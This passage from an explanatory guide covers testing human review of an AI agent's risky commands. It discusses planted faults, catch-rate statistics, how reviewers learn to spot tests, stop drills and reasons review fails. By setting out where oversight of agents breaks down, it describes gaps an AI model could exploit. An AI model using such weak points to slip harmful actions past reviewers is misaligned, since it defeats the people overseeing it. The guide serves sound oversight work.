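| 400 | 26% to 35% | 0.90 | 80 weeks |

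The shop should therefore use the tests mainly to judge its oversight arrangements. If four engineers each get one planted fault a day, the tests produce 100 results in five weeks. That is enough for a useful estimate of the engineers' average catch rate, but not enough to rank them or decide who gets a bonus.

Three misses in a row can warn a company that a reviewer may have stopped reading, without a five-week wait. Over 20 tests, a reviewer who catches 80% of faults has an 11% chance of missing three in a row, while one who catches 30% has a 99% chance. Since good reviewers will sometimes trigger the warning too, the right response is a conversation or a break, not a penalty.

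### How planted faults distort attention and trust

Planted faults make harmful requests more common, and people detect common targets better than rare ones. If the engineer reviews 30 risky actions a day, 0.8 of them on average are really harmful, so one planted fault a day more than doubles the number of harmful requests the engineer sees. Airports plant images partly for this reason. But the tests may raise the catch rate they are meant to measure, so a company that tests for a month and then stops can't assume the result still holds.

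Reviewers can also learn to recognise the tests. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which officers judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. An engineer might notice that planted deletions always have the same wording, and catch every one but miss real deletions that are worded differently. The airport checked for this problem by sending people through security with real prohibited items, in nearly 1,200 attempts. Officers who did better on the planted images were also more likely to catch these items. Earlier research had found a modest link in one set of data and none in another. Approving an agent's commands is also a more varied task than looking for weapons, so the shop should compare its test results with the real faults its audits find.

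Tests can also make engineers suspicious. After seeing that one of their programs had failed, a participant in *Looks Fine to Me* thought "there might be a trap" and checked more thoroughly. An engineer in that state of mind may refuse more harmless requests, which is why the false alarm figure is necessary. A more dangerous reaction is to assume that an alarming request is only a test and not report it, so the company should tell engineers to treat every request as real until the software reveals otherwise.

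The tests can also make the engineer trust the agent less than its real record deserves, if they believe the agent wrote the planted faults. Revealing each test immediately helps prevent this. The company should also keep planted faults out of the agent's record and out of any data a developer might use to train it.

### Rehearsing a stop and acting on the results

To test whether anyone can stop an agent that has gone wrong, the company can give an agent a harmless job on a copy of the database, have it trigger the alert for missing orders at an unannounced time, and measure how long each stage of the response takes. This needs a separate test because approving requests doesn't show whether people can stop an agent.

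Suppose the stop takes 12 minutes: nine before the engineer notices the alert, one to decide and two until the last command ends. At $200 a minute, as in the earlier example, a real deletion would have cost $2,400. A louder alert or an automatic pause would save more time than extra training in how to press the button, because most of the delay came before the engineer noticed the alert. The drill should also test whether the stop reached queued jobs and other agents, and whether a colleague can carry it out when the engineer is away.

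When test results fall below the limit, the company needs to know where the review failed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants tested a risk specific to the task in 40 of 71 cases. In 35 of these, the test produced evidence of the defect. The participant misread the evidence in five cases, and recognised the defect but failed to fix it in another four. Each kind of failure calls for a different change:

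- If the engineer never opened the evidence, the company can cut the number of requests, allow more time or put the crucial fact in the prompt.
- If the engineer saw the evidence but misread it, practice on the underlying task or a reviewer who knows the data better is more likely to help.
- If the engineer recognised the fault and approved it anyway, the cause may be a deadline or fear of blame, and someone else should make that decision.

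The company should also narrow what the agent may do while it makes the change. If the agent was allowed to correct ten live records a day because a person reviewed its work, it should correct fewer, or none, until new tests show that the review works.
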